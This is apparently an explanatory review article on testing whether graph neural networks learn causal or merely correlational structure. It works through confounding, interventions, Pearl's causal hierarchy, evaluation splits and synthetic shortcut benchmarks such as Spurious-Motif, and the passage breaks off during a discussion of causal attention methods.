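# Whether graph neural networks learn causal or only associational structure, and how to test it

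## What it means for a graph neural network to learn causal structure

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from a graph. A graph is a set of nodes, such as atoms in a molecule, genes in a cell, regions of a brain or sensors along a road, with edges between some pairs of them. The GNN builds a representation of each node from that node's own data and its neighbours' data. *Position*, a critique of the field's benchmarks by Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), reports that researchers have used GNNs to discover new antibiotics and forecast the weather.

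A graph neural network can predict well whether its edges represent causal effects, where changing one node changes the next, or only correlations. Correlations work just as well for prediction until someone intervenes in the system. The difference may never matter for recommending films, but it matters a great deal to a biologist deciding which gene to switch off if the network was trained on cells in which nobody had switched that gene off.

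### Graphs and message passing

An edge may point from one node to another or simply join the two. Each node starts with numerical features, such as the type of an atom or the measured activity of a gene. The network then repeats a step called message passing a fixed number of times. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) gave this step its general form by showing that at least eight earlier models were variants of a single scheme. In each round, every node adds up the messages from its neighbours and combines the total with its current representation. After the last round, a readout function turns the node representations into a prediction.

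Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, work with a simple version of the update:

hᵢ′ = σ(W₁hᵢ + W₂ Σⱼ hⱼ + b)

Here hᵢ is the current representation of node i, the sum runs over its neighbours j, b is a constant and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training determines W₁, the weight on the node's own representation, and W₂, the weight on its neighbours' representations.

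Take three genes, X, Y and Z, with edges X–Z and Z–Y, and let their measured activities be 2, 4 and 6. Set W₁ to 1 and W₂ to 0.5, and leave out b and σ. One round of message passing gives:

- X: 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5
- Y: 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7
- Z: 6 + 0.5 × (2 + 4) = 9

X and Y are not neighbours, so neither receives anything from the other in the first round. In the second round X becomes 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, of which 1 comes from Y's starting value, relayed through Z. Each further round lets information travel one more edge.

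Now suppose somebody adds a third edge, X–Y, because the activities of those two genes correlate. In the first round X becomes 2 + 0.5 × (6 + 4) = 7 and Y becomes 4 + 0.5 × (6 + 2) = 8. The calculation is the same for the new edge as for the old ones, because the formula has one weight for all neighbours and no term that depends on where an edge came from.

### Confounders and interventions

Suppose that in the cell gene Z drives both X and Y, while X and Y have no influence on each other. A structural causal model expresses this with one assignment per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes (its parents) and a noise term of its own:

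- Z := noise_Z
- X := Z + noise_X
- Y := Z + noise_Y

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) stress in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that the sign := marks an assignment: the right-hand side produces the left, and the equation cannot be reversed. Z is a confounder of X and Y, a common cause that makes them correlate though neither affects the other. A biologist who measures many such cells will find that X and Y rise and fall together, and can predict one from the other quite well.

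An intervention sets a variable from outside. Written do(X = 0), it replaces the line for X with X := 0 and leaves the other two lines alone. On the graph this amounts to cutting every arrow that points into X. Z stays at its usual level, and so does Y. Merely observing a cell in which X happens to be 0 is another matter, because such a cell probably has a low Z and therefore a low Y. In symbols, with both sums running over the values of Z:

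- after observing x: p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)
- after setting x: p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(z) p(y | x, z)

The two lines differ only in the weight on each value of Z, because the biologist learns something about Z from observing X but not from setting it.

In *Causality*, Peters (2018) gives a toy data set in which two genes show the same strong correlation with a trait. When the activity of either gene is 6, the trait very probably lies between 12 and 16. One gene causes the trait, so deleting it lowers the trait. The other gene only shares a common cause with the trait, so deleting it has no effect on the trait. Peters writes that someone who has the measurements but doesn't know the causes can only answer "I do not know" when asked about a deletion, because the measurements can be the same whether or not the gene acts on the trait.

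In *Relating Graph Neural Networks to Structural Causal Models*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea of an intervention to GNNs. A node under intervention stops receiving messages from its parents but still sends its own. In the three-gene example with the extra X–Y edge, setting X to 0 gives Y = 4 + 0.5 × (6 + 0) = 7 after the first round, instead of 8. The network therefore predicts that switching off X will lower Y, but in the cell it does not.

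Deleting the X–Y edge solves only part of the problem. With the X–Z and Z–Y edges left and two rounds of message passing, Y still drops from 11.5 to 11, because the change at X passes backwards along the X–Z edge to Z and then to Y. Y stays the same only if the edges are directed, Z→X and Z→Y, and messages follow those directions.

### What an edge stands for

Some graph edges represent physical connections, while others are produced by a rule. In QM9, the collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules on which Gilmer and colleagues tested their models, nodes are atoms and edges are chemical bonds, with the type of bond and the distance between atoms attached. In two common traffic benchmarks, two road sensors share an edge if a score based on the distance between them passes a threshold, a procedure that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call "fundamentally arbitrary" in their position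 paper. They also note that edges can be sensible and still useless for the task. A citation is a real relation between two scientific articles, but an article's text may be a better guide to its subject than its citations are.

In biology and medicine, many edges represent correlations. An edge in a brain graph often means that activity in two regions rises and falls together. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025) point out in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* that heartbeat and breathing inflate such links during a resting scan. Gene networks inferred from expression data (measurements of how active each gene is) have the same weakness as the X–Y edge above, since two genes may correlate because a third regulates both.

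Curated databases are better, but the edges they record don't necessarily represent causal effects. Protein interaction networks, for example, combine direct physical contacts with indirect associations through a shared complex. PDGrapher, a GNN that proposes which genes to target to move a diseased cell towards a treated state, nonetheless uses such a network as a proxy for the causal graph. Mesinovic and colleagues recommend treating all biological networks as candidate causal structures until there is interventional evidence, which seems the right default.

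A network can also set the strength of its edges itself. Graph attention networks, described in the review *Exploring Causal Learning through Graph Neural Networks* (Job, Tao and colleagues, 2023), weight each neighbour by its importance to the node. Training adjusts those weights to reduce prediction error. A heavy weight therefore marks a neighbour that helps prediction, as X helps to predict Y in the example above whenever Z is unmeasured.

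Modellers can include information about how edges differ in a network's input. In the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, the message can depend on features of the edge, and one of the earlier models they cover has a separate weight matrix for each edge label, so single and double bonds can act differently. This works when the label records the distinction that matters, but modellers can't label an edge "causal" without already knowing that it is.

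### Three claims that papers run together

The claim that a GNN has learned causal structure can mean three things. The edge claim is that the edges, whether supplied by a researcher or learned by the model, match real effects, meaning that an edge runs from Z to Y only if setting Z to different values changes Y. The reliance claim is that the model's predictions depend on the right edges, so deleting those edges would change the predictions and deleting the rest would not. The intervention claim is that the model correctly predicts the real-world effects of setting a variable from outside.

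A network given the correct causal graph can still fail to predict the effect of an intervention. For example, a network could be given the correct graph, Z→X and Z→Y, and trained to predict tomorrow's activity of Y in cells that hardly change from day to day. Today's activity of Y is nearly enough to make that prediction, so training could leave W₂ close to zero. The model would then barely use the edges, and if a biologist switched off Z, it would wrongly predict that Y carries on as before.

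Training can also make a network use edges it should ignore. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues (2023) built a task in which the label depends only on the sum of the node features, and each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of being connected. The same architecture reached 94.5% accuracy with these random edges and 97.5% with no edges at all. Setting W₂ to zero would have closed the gap, but training did not do this. They also proved that unlimited data may not help a simplified one-layer network. For some pairs of graph distributions, a network trained on unlimited data from the first errs on at least a quarter of cases from the second, even though the edges are irrelevant to the label in both.

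A network can rely on the right edges even when the other two claims are false. Suppose a network predicts Z from X and Y on the graph that includes the false X–Y edge. In one round of message passing, Z receives messages along its two real connections, and the false edge does not affect the prediction. The graph is still wrong, and the model also fails under intervention. If X is switched off, the model predicts a lower Z, although X is an effect of Z and switching it off would not change Z.

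When the task is to label a whole graph, researchers usually describe what a model relies on in terms of subgraphs. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) gives a typical formulation, in which a causal subgraph determines the label, a spurious subgraph (a shortcut) only correlates with it, and a good model predicts for the "right reason" by using the causal one. That paper and several others also call the shortcut subgraph a "confounder", but in the statistical literature a confounder is a common cause, such as gene Z.

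Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper objection in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference*. Methods of this kind treat a whole subgraph as one causal variable, and the paper proves that this merging can break the standard assumptions that connect causal graphs to statistics. This happens, for instance, when the merged block contains both a cause and an effect of some variable outside it. Merging is safe under certain conditions, but checking them requires partial knowledge of the true causal relations, which the methods are meant to find.

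A model can predict the effects of interventions correctly without a correct graph. If the training data include enough experiments, it can learn from those instead. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) reports a test on NORMAN, a data set of cells in which experimenters had altered the activity of one or two genes. Replacing half of the model's biological edges with random ones lowered its R² (the share of the variation that its predictions account for) on single-gene experiments from 0.945 to 0.927. The drop recurred across the paper's measures, which supports the view that the biological edges help, but it was small, about the size of the spread the paper gives for each figure.

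Experiments like this one need a control, because a graph can help merely by limiting how many connections a model has. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) describes a control that replaces the graph's edges with the same number of random ones. Any benefit that remains cannot come from the biology the original edges represent.

The three claims support one another under the right conditions. Zečević and colleagues proved that when their type of GNN runs on the true causal graph, it can recover the effect of an intervention if and only if that effect can be determined from the graph and the observational data. They also proved that fitting the observational data alone almost never determines the effects of interventions. The first result assumes the edge claim. Their experiments used simulations and small standard benchmarks.

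### Two kinds of accuracy

Associational accuracy is how well a model predicts new data that arise in the same way as its training data. Interventional accuracy is how well it predicts outcomes after an outside intervention changes a variable or an edge, including changes that never occurred in training. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the second idea by defining interventional risk as the probability that the model's answer differs from the true system's for an intervention drawn at random from a fixed set of allowed interventions.

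A network can predict accurately without learning causal structure. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers (ordinary convolutional networks, with no graph) on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits in which the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited a single digit to break the link between hue and shape, the networks' predictions differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate as labels based only on hue.

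How much a false edge harms a model's predictions depends on which kind of accuracy a researcher measures and what information the model has. *Predicting the genetic component of gene expression using gene regulatory networks* (2024) compares causal, correlational and random gene networks as inputs to models that predict gene activity. Causal networks generally did better when the models had only genetic variants as input. When the models also had the measured activity of each gene's parents, correlational networks did well too. The paper's explanation is that the measured activity is informative enough to make the quality of the network matter less.

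Researchers have tested the three claims in seven settings. Two concern the edge claim. In one, researchers try to recover a known interaction graph from tables and particle trajectories, and in the other, they check gene-network edges against experiments that perturb the genes. Four concern reliance. Synthetic graphs with a planted shortcut test it most cleanly, because the experimenter knows which subgraph determines the label. Deleting edges from a trained model's input tests it most directly. Tests on molecules with unfamiliar core structures, or from unfamiliar laboratory assays, give indirect evidence, since a model that relies on shortcuts should do worse on them. Similar indirect evidence comes from studies of diagnosis from brain scans and blood samples, in which researchers also compare the connections a model picks out with earlier medical findings. Only one setting tests the intervention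 claim, by having models predict how a cell responds when an experimenter switches a gene on or off. Researchers built the GNN called GEARS for this task.

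## Why held-out accuracy cannot tell causes from correlations

Researchers usually measure a network's accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the data into folds, often five or ten, train the network on all but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has served as the test. This reveals whether a network has merely memorised its training data, but not whether it relies on causes or on correlations. Two small invented systems illustrate why.

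### Two worlds with the same data

Let B and C be two genes, each on (1) or off (0), joined by an edge in the network's input graph.

In world 1, a third gene Z, which nobody measures, behaves like a fair coin. B copies Z with probability 0.9, and C separately copies Z with probability 0.9. B has no effect on C. In world 2 there is no Z. B is itself a fair coin, and C copies B with probability 0.82. The four combinations of B and C are equally common in the two worlds:

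| B | C | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41 | ½ × 0.82 = 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | ½ × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | ½ × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41 | ½ × 0.82 = 0.41 |

In either world, the best way to predict C from B is to guess that they are equal, which is right in 82% of cells. Every fold is a sample from the same table, so accuracy on each is 82%, apart from sampling noise. Collecting ten times as many cells reduces the noise but doesn't help determine which world the cells came from.

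Now a biologist switches B on or off at will. In world 1, C still copies Z, and Z matches the biologist's choice half the time, so the rule scores 50%. In world 2, C follows B however B got its value, so the rule still scores 82%.

### A second site

Testing on data from a second laboratory seems to help tell causes from correlations. Suppose that laboratory grows the world 1 cells under conditions where B copies Z with probability only 0.6, while C copies Z as before. The rule is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%.

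The fall from 82% to 58% does not prove that the edge was spurious. Suppose the cells come from world 2, and C copies B with probability 0.82 in the first laboratory and 0.58 in the second. The data from both laboratories would be the same as before, but the edge would be real in both and merely weaker in the second, where a biologist who switches B on would find C on in 58% of cells.

The fall in accuracy becomes evidence once we know what stayed the same. If the biologist knows that the laboratories differ only in what drives B, then world 2 implies a copying rate of 0.82 in both, and the observed 58% rules out world 2. The formal theory of causal models makes a similar assumption, that each mechanism stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. Accuracy figures don't show whether moving to another laboratory or hospital changes only one mechanism, so that has to be established from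 knowledge of the laboratories or hospitals themselves.

Stable accuracy does not prove that the rule is causal either. If both copying rates in world 1 are the same in the second laboratory, the rule scores 82% there too, although B still has no effect on C. With those rates, it also scores 82% if Z is on in 80% of the second laboratory's cells instead of half, but its accuracy then differs with the value of B. C is on in 88% of cells where B is on, and off in only 65% of cells where B is off. In world 2, making B more common would leave both figures at 82%. Comparing these two rates across sites is a more sensitive check than comparing overall accuracy, though it relies on the same assumption about what stays fixed.

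### The causal hierarchy theorem

The same ambiguity arises beyond coins. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) sorts questions into three layers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Layer 1, association, includes questions such as how likely C is to be on in a cell where B is on. Layer 2, intervention, includes how likely C is to be on if someone switches B on. Layer 3, counterfactuals, includes whether a patient who took a drug and died would have survived without it.

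Layer 2 (intervention) collapses to layer 1 (observation) for a given system if every structural causal model that gives the same answers as the system at layer 1 also does so at layer 2. Observation alone would then settle every question about interventions. By the causal hierarchy theorem, if a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability that any layer collapses to a lower one is zero.

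The result is stronger for layers 1 and 2, where that collapse never happens. If the variables depend on one another, we can construct a second model with the same joint distribution in which a single hidden variable sets all the observed variables and none of them affects another. World 1 is such a model for world 2.

Even if two variables are independent in the data, one may affect the other. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment X and a recovery Y, in which all four combinations of treated or untreated and recovered or not are equally common. These data fit a model in which the treatment does nothing, but they also fit a model in which it helps some patients. In the second model, each patient has two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, and gets the treatment exactly when the coins match. A patient recovers if U₁ = 1, and also if U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 and the patient has had the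 treatment. The patients whom the treatment would help never get it, so the data show no correlation. If a doctor treats everybody, recovery rises from one half to three quarters. A network trained on the original records would learn to ignore the edge from X to Y.

A more flexible network does not solve this problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that a causal model built from neural networks can represent any structural causal model, but that the hierarchy theorem still applies to it. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows how large the difference between observational and interventional information can be. For one family of systems with n variables, a description of constant length can answer the observational questions, but answering the interventional ones takes a number of bits that grows with n². This gap remains even with infinite observational data. The result is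 a worst case, and real gene networks may be easier.

The theorem concerns what follows from lower-layer data alone, so it doesn't prevent anyone from combining observations with assumptions. A biologist who knows that B acts before C, and that the two have no common cause, can take the effect of B on C directly from the 82%. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes researchers who make causal assumptions as working with a subset of all possible causal models, and their inference is valid if the true model is in that subset. Bareinboim and colleagues note that milder assumptions often let an algorithm recover parts of the causal graph from observational data. One such assumption is faithfulness, which means roughly that variables are independent only where the causal graph makes them so. The treatment example violates this assumption. The theorem is also no obstacle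 for a network that trains on experiments, since those are already layer 2 data.

### Putting the assumptions into the network

A causal graph is one way to state such assumptions, and a GNN takes a graph as input, so combining the two seems natural. Zečević and colleagues did this with an interventional layer, in which a node under intervention no longer receives messages from its parents. The output is the same as that of an ordinary layer run on the graph with the arrows into the intervened nodes removed.

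Suppose a researcher measures Z and gives this layer the graph of world 1, Z→B and Z→C. An intervention on B removes the message from Z to B. C still receives a message only from Z, so the layer correctly leaves its prediction for C unchanged. If the researcher instead supplies the graph of world 2, B→C, there is no message to remove, and the prediction for C changes with the new value of B, which is correct in world 2. If the researcher supplies the wrong graph, the layer uses it in the same way and makes the wrong prediction. The causal knowledge comes from the graph, and training on observational data does not test whether that graph is correct.

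Their central theorem states that such a network can recover an effect if and only if the graph and the observational data determine it. The theorem assumes that the graph is correct and that no two variables share a hidden cause. World 1 with Z unmeasured breaks the second assumption. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) points out that a standard GNN's adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes are linked, cannot record a hidden common cause. When there are no hidden common causes and the graph is known, standard formulas already give the effect of every intervention from observational data. The theorem therefore shows that a GNN can match those formulas, but it does not cover cases where hidden causes make some effects recoverable and others not.

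Zečević and colleagues ran small experiments. They simulated three systems of four yes-or-no variables each (a chain, a confounder and a longer confounding path) and three textbook networks, the largest of which has eight variables. They generated 10,000 samples for each intervention and trained the graph neural network on those samples. The experiments therefore show that it can fit interventional data, but not whether it can predict the effects of interventions from observational data alone.

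Even so, the fits were uneven. On the four-variable systems, the largest error in an estimated average effect was 0.2, which the paper calls 10% of the largest possible error. An error of that size would be nearly a third of the effect of B on C in world 2, which is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. An architecture that fitted two interventions on a burglar-alarm network failed to fit four. The layer encodes where an intervention happens but not what value it sets, so the model made the same predictions with and without an intervention on earthquakes, which have no parents in that network.

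### Random splits and linked nodes

Researchers without a trustworthy graph can still choose more carefully which data to hold out. A random split, which assigns each example to training or testing by chance, detects overfitting because a network that has memorised noise will do worse on the held-out examples. It does not detect any difference between world 1 and world 2.

On a graph, a random split can fail even as a test of associational accuracy, because the examples are not independent. Suppose the world 1 cells come in large batches, Z has one value for a whole batch, the graph links cells in the same batch, and no cell affects another. A researcher puts a random 90% of the cells in the training set. A network that takes the known labels of neighbouring training nodes as an input can infer Z almost perfectly from whether C is on in most of the cells linked to a test cell. It then predicts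 C with 90% accuracy instead of 82%. In a new batch, where nobody has measured C yet, the network has to rely on the cell's own value of B, and accuracy returns to 82%.

Networks that don't take labels as input can also leak test data, though less obviously. During training, message passing mixes the features of test nodes into the representations of neighboring training nodes, so the test data influence the weights. Holding out whole batches or whole disconnected pieces of the graph, or deleting every edge between training and test nodes, fixes both problems.

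Randomly splitting edges can also leak test answers into training. When the task is to predict missing edges, the researcher hides some edges and trains on the rest. Software often stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, so if the split hides only X→Y, Y→X stays in the training graph and reveals the hidden edge.

In networks built from correlations, the training edges can reveal the held-out ones. Suppose researchers draw an edge wherever two genes correlate above 0.6, and gene Z correlates at 0.9 with both X and Y. The correlation between X and Y then cannot be lower than 0.9 × 0.9 − (1 − 0.9²) = 0.62, so the other two correlations imply the X–Y edge even when it is held out. A model can therefore score well by completing triangles, regardless of how the genes affect one another.

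### Holding out an environment

Leave-one-environment-out testing holds out all the data from one hospital, laboratory or assay, trains on the others, and repeats this for each environment. It removes leakage between environments, provided no edges connect them. It can also detect shortcuts whose strength varies between environments. When the second laboratory is held out, the world 1 rule scores 58%.

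Leave-one-environment-out testing misses any confounder that works the same way everywhere. Mesinovic and colleagues cite a pneumonia study in which models learned to rate patients with asthma as lower risk, because the training hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and they did better. If every hospital treats asthma this way, the rule will hold up in each held-out hospital. The rule fails when a doctor uses the score to decide who can do without intensive treatment. Leave-one-environment-out testing also raises false alarms, since a real effect may be weaker in one environment, as in altered world 2. Researchers have run such splits on molecules from unfamiliar assays and on brain scans from unfamiliar hospitals, and in both fields the result depends on what the environments have in common.

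### Holding out an intervention

When the data include experiments, researchers can hold out every example of one intervention. For example, they might train a model on untouched cells and cells with other genes switched, then test it on cells with B switched. This test detects whether the model fails to predict the effects of an intervention. On it, the rule that C equals B scores 50% in world 1 and 82% in world 2.

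If researchers divide the cells at random, cells with B switched off end up in both the training and test sets, and the network can pass the test by remembering the average response to that experiment. This is still a random split, but on interventional data.

Even a proper split can make a model look better than it is. In world 1, a model that always predicts "nothing changes" is exactly right about switching B but would be badly wrong about switching Z, which changes C in 80% of cells. When many interventions have weak or similar effects, predicting the average effect for all of them can score well, and in gene-switching experiments this baseline has proved hard to beat. A model's success on one held-out gene is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on a gene that works differently. A researcher also has to know what each experiment changed. Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2024),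 in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, note that the effect of an experiment can't always be attributed to a single variable.

### Holding out a pair of variables

Schkoda and colleagues propose a test that needs no experiments. It applies to causal discovery algorithms, which take a table of observations and return a causal graph. The procedure for a pair of variables X and Y, with other variables Z₁ to Zₖ, is:

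1. Run the algorithm on a copy of the data without Y, and again on a copy without X.
2. Combine the two resulting graphs to work out whether X and Y are linked and what their parents are.
3. Use this to predict how X and Y are related, although the algorithm has never seen them together.
4. Compare the prediction with the actual relation, which the full data set contains.

The researchers repeat this for every pair they can and average the errors. Step 3 works because a graph can imply a relation that the separate tables leave open. If the two graphs are X→Z and Z→Y, the only full graph that fits is X→Z→Y. X and Y are then independent once Z is known, and

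P(y | x) = Σ P(y | z) P(z | x)

If the copying probability is 0.9 at both steps, X and Y should agree in 82% of cases. If they agree in only 60%, something in the graphs is wrong. This calculation is justified only with a causal model. Schkoda and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate cases, the two partial tables do not determine the joint distribution of X and Y, or even the sign of their correlation.

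They also ask how much of the success is due to the graph. Their baseline makes its predictions by assuming that X and Y are independent given the other variables, or a random selection of them. In the three-variable chain, the baseline and the causal graph both predict 82%, so passing the test on this chain is not evidence for the arrows. Evidence for the graph has to come from larger systems, where the choice of which variables to condition on makes a difference.

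The test fails on the example that opened this discussion. In world 1 with Z hidden, only B and C are left, so no third variable connects the two tables. The test still fails when Z is measured, because the partial graphs Z→B and Z→C fit three different worlds, one where Z drives both genes, one where Z drives B and B drives C, and one where Z drives C and C drives B.

In simulations, the test's results reflected how accurate the graphs were. On random graphs of ten variables, predictions from the correct partial graphs beat the baseline. With graphs learned by two existing discovery algorithms, prediction error rose with the number of mistakes in the graph. The method could not make a prediction in 23% of cases for one algorithm and 3% for the other.

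The test can expose an algorithm whose graphs contradict each other, but it uses only observational data and can't replace an experiment. It also doesn't apply directly to most GNNs, which predict labels and don't output a causal graph. In an experiment closer to the GNN setting, Schkoda and colleagues trained a neural network with no built-in causal model to predict the correlation of X and Y from the two partial tables. It beat the baseline in most cases, and a second, simpler network could predict the causal relation between X and Z from the first network's internal representation better than by guessing from average frequencies. Beating such guesses is a low bar, but the result suggests that training on a task where causal structure helps can lead a network to represent some of that structure.

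### Scoring the effects themselves

Besides choosing what to hold out, researchers have to choose what to score. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, distinguish structural measures, which compare a learned graph with the true one, observational measures, which score ordinary predictions, and interventional measures, which compare predicted with actual effects of an intervention. One example they give of an interventional measure is the total variation distance:

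½ Σ | P(o | do(t)) − P̂(o | do(t)) |

where P is the true distribution of outcomes o after setting a treatment to t, and P̂ is the model's estimate. Suppose someone fits the graph of world 2 to cells from world 1. After switching B on, the model predicts that C is on with probability 0.82, when the truth is 0.5. The distance is ½ × (0.32 + 0.32) = 0.32, while an observational measure finds no error at all.

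Structural measures also have a flaw, which is that they ignore how strongly one variable affects another. The most common, structural Hamming distance, counts the edges a researcher would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the graph. Missing an edge from B to C adds one to the count whether C copies B with probability 0.82 or 0.51. But the total variation distance between the true distribution of C when B is set and the one predicted without the edge is 0.32 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. In simulations by Gentzel and colleagues, with graphs learned from 5,000 samples, the structural and interventional scores correlated only very weakly. Garant (2016) had already reported in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* that the two often correspond poorly.

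Few researchers measured the effects of interventions when they evaluated causal models. Gentzel and colleagues surveyed 111 papers on causal modelling from 2014 to 2018, of which 91 reported some evaluation. Of these, 50 used structural measures and 13 used interventional ones. Only 6 of the 13 applied interventional measures to data from real systems.

To show that it could be done, they ran the same queries on a Postgres database under different configuration settings, which gave them the true effect of each setting. They then kept only one run per query, choosing the setting according to a feature of the query, as a database administrator might. The resulting data were confounded and resembled ordinary observations, but the true effects were known. They also generated artificial data from models fitted to the real measurements, and on some systems the algorithms ranked differently on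 these data than on the real data.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS, which accepted Gentzel and colleagues' paper in 2019, published the reviewers' objections. One reviewer agreed with the message but said that statisticians had made the same point earlier and in more detail, and that the paper gave too little guidance on how to run a convincing evaluation. Neither objection undermines the argument. Another reviewer observed that if the learned graph is correct, the predicted effects will be correct too, as long as the form of the relationships is known. Gentzel and colleagues accept that measures of the graph and of the predicted effects agree on a perfect model, but their argument concerns imperfect models, which in practice means nearly all of them. The same reviewer suspected, even after Gentzel and colleagues replied, that the algorithms gave different results because they had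 too few samples, not because real data differ from artificial data. The published experiments don't exclude this.

Schkoda and colleagues raise a different objection. They call relying entirely on interventions a serious limitation, because experiments are expensive and even well-known experimental "ground truth" has been challenged. Their method is meant for cases where nobody can intervene.

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the warning about artificial data. It compared classical, neural and pretrained discovery methods on a set of real tables and 1,200 simulated systems, some randomly generated and others based on real-world processes or scientific formulas. The rankings changed substantially from one type of data to another. Pretrained methods are also harder to evaluate, because their training data may come from the same kind of generator as the test data. The benchmark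 scores the graphs that the methods recover, using structural Hamming distance and a similar measure, so a high rank does not show that a method can predict what an intervention will do.

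## Synthetic graphs with a planted spurious correlation

In a real molecule or brain scan, nobody knows for certain which part of the graph determines the label, so it is hard to check whether a network relies on that part. Researchers can instead build graphs by joining a piece that determines the label (the causal subgraph) to a piece that has no bearing on it (the shortcut subgraph). They choose how often a given shortcut accompanies a given label in the training data, then pair the pieces at random in the test data. A network that uses the causal subgraph should do about as well on the test data as in training, while one that uses the shortcut should fail.

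### Spurious-Motif

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used collection of such graphs called Spurious-Motif. It has 18,000 graphs, each made of a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) attached to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The label is the type of motif, so random guessing is right 33% of the time. Each motif is paired with one base. In the training set, a motif appears on its paired base with probability b, and on each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. At b = 0.9, for example, 90% of houses might be attached to trees, 5% to ladders and 5% to wheels. At b = 1/3, motif and base are uncorrelated.

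At b = 0.9, a rule that predicts the label from the base alone is right for 90% of graphs drawn in the same way as the training set, so it would score well in cross-validation. On the test set, where any motif can be attached to any base, it is right for only a third of graphs.

Ordinary training scored 43.0% on the test set when the training data were balanced, 39.7% at b = 0.5, 38.9% at b = 0.7 and 33.6% at b = 0.9. The score at b = 0.9 is chance, which suggests that the network had learned little beyond the base. But the score is low even with balanced training data, which contain no shortcut. Wu and colleagues also put larger bases in the test set to widen the gap between training and test data, and a network can fail on unfamiliar sizes without relying on a shortcut. Only the fall from 43.0% to 33.6% is due to the planted correlation.

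Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, turned pictures of handwritten digits into graphs of at most 75 nodes, each representing a patch of the picture, and gave every digit a usual background colour. As a control, they used two test sets, one with the same link between digit and colour as the training data and one with no link. On the first, the accuracy of three ordinary GNNs roughly matched the share of training graphs with the usual colour. On the second, a standard graph convolutional network scored 50.4% when that share was 80%, 29.0% at 90% and 13.5% at 95%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten digits.

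Using both test sets shows why a network fails. A network that has learned the colours does well on the first and scores at chance on the second, while one that has learned nothing scores at chance on both.

### Methods that split the graph in two

Several methods try to make a GNN ignore the shortcut. They train one component to score the edges (and sometimes the nodes), use the scores to divide each graph into a presumed causal part and a remainder, and predict the label from the causal part. The correct division isn't given during training, so the training objective has to favour it.

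Wu and colleagues call their method DIR, for "discovering invariant rationale". It works as follows:

1. A GNN scores every edge. The top share, for example 40%, becomes the causal part, and the other edges become the shortcut part.
2. The method stores the shortcut parts of the training graphs and combines each causal part with shortcut parts from other graphs.
3. Training minimises the average error over these combinations plus λ times the variance of the error from one shortcut part to another, where λ is a constant that the researcher sets.

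At test time only the causal part produces the prediction. Wu and colleagues describe step 2 as an intervention, do(S = s), on the shortcut part S, but it actually intervenes on whichever part the network has labeled the shortcut. Suppose that b = 0.9 and the network has wrongly put the tree in the causal part. Swapping the other part leaves the tree in place, so the rule "a tree means a house" is wrong for 10% of the tree graphs whatever the method swaps in, and the variance is zero. The correct rule also has zero variance but makes no errors, so it scores better on the objective only because of the few graphs with an unusual base. Wu and colleagues prove that the true causal part satisfies their principle, but satisfying the principle identifies the causal part only under an extra uniqueness condition.

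Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, proposed causal attention learning (CAL). Every node and edge gets two attention scores that add up to 1, one for the causal part and one for the shortcut part. Training then has three aims. The causal part should predict the label, the shortcut part should give a prediction spread evenly over the classes, and the causal part should still predict the label when combined with shortcut parts from other graphs. The third aim imitates the formula for the effect of an intervention:

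P(Y | do(C)) = Σ P(Y | C, s) P(s)

Here C is the causal part, Y is the label and the sum runs over shortcut parts s. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for setting gene X, with the shortcut in place of gene Z. Sui and colleagues combine the network's internal representations instead of the graphs themselves, because cutting and joining real molecules could violate chemical rules such as valency.

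The second aim is poorly suited to a planted shortcut. In the training data a tree predicts a house, so a good classifier given only the tree would not spread its prediction evenly across the classes. Training can reduce this part of the loss by moving the tree into the causal part, which is the opposite of the method's purpose.

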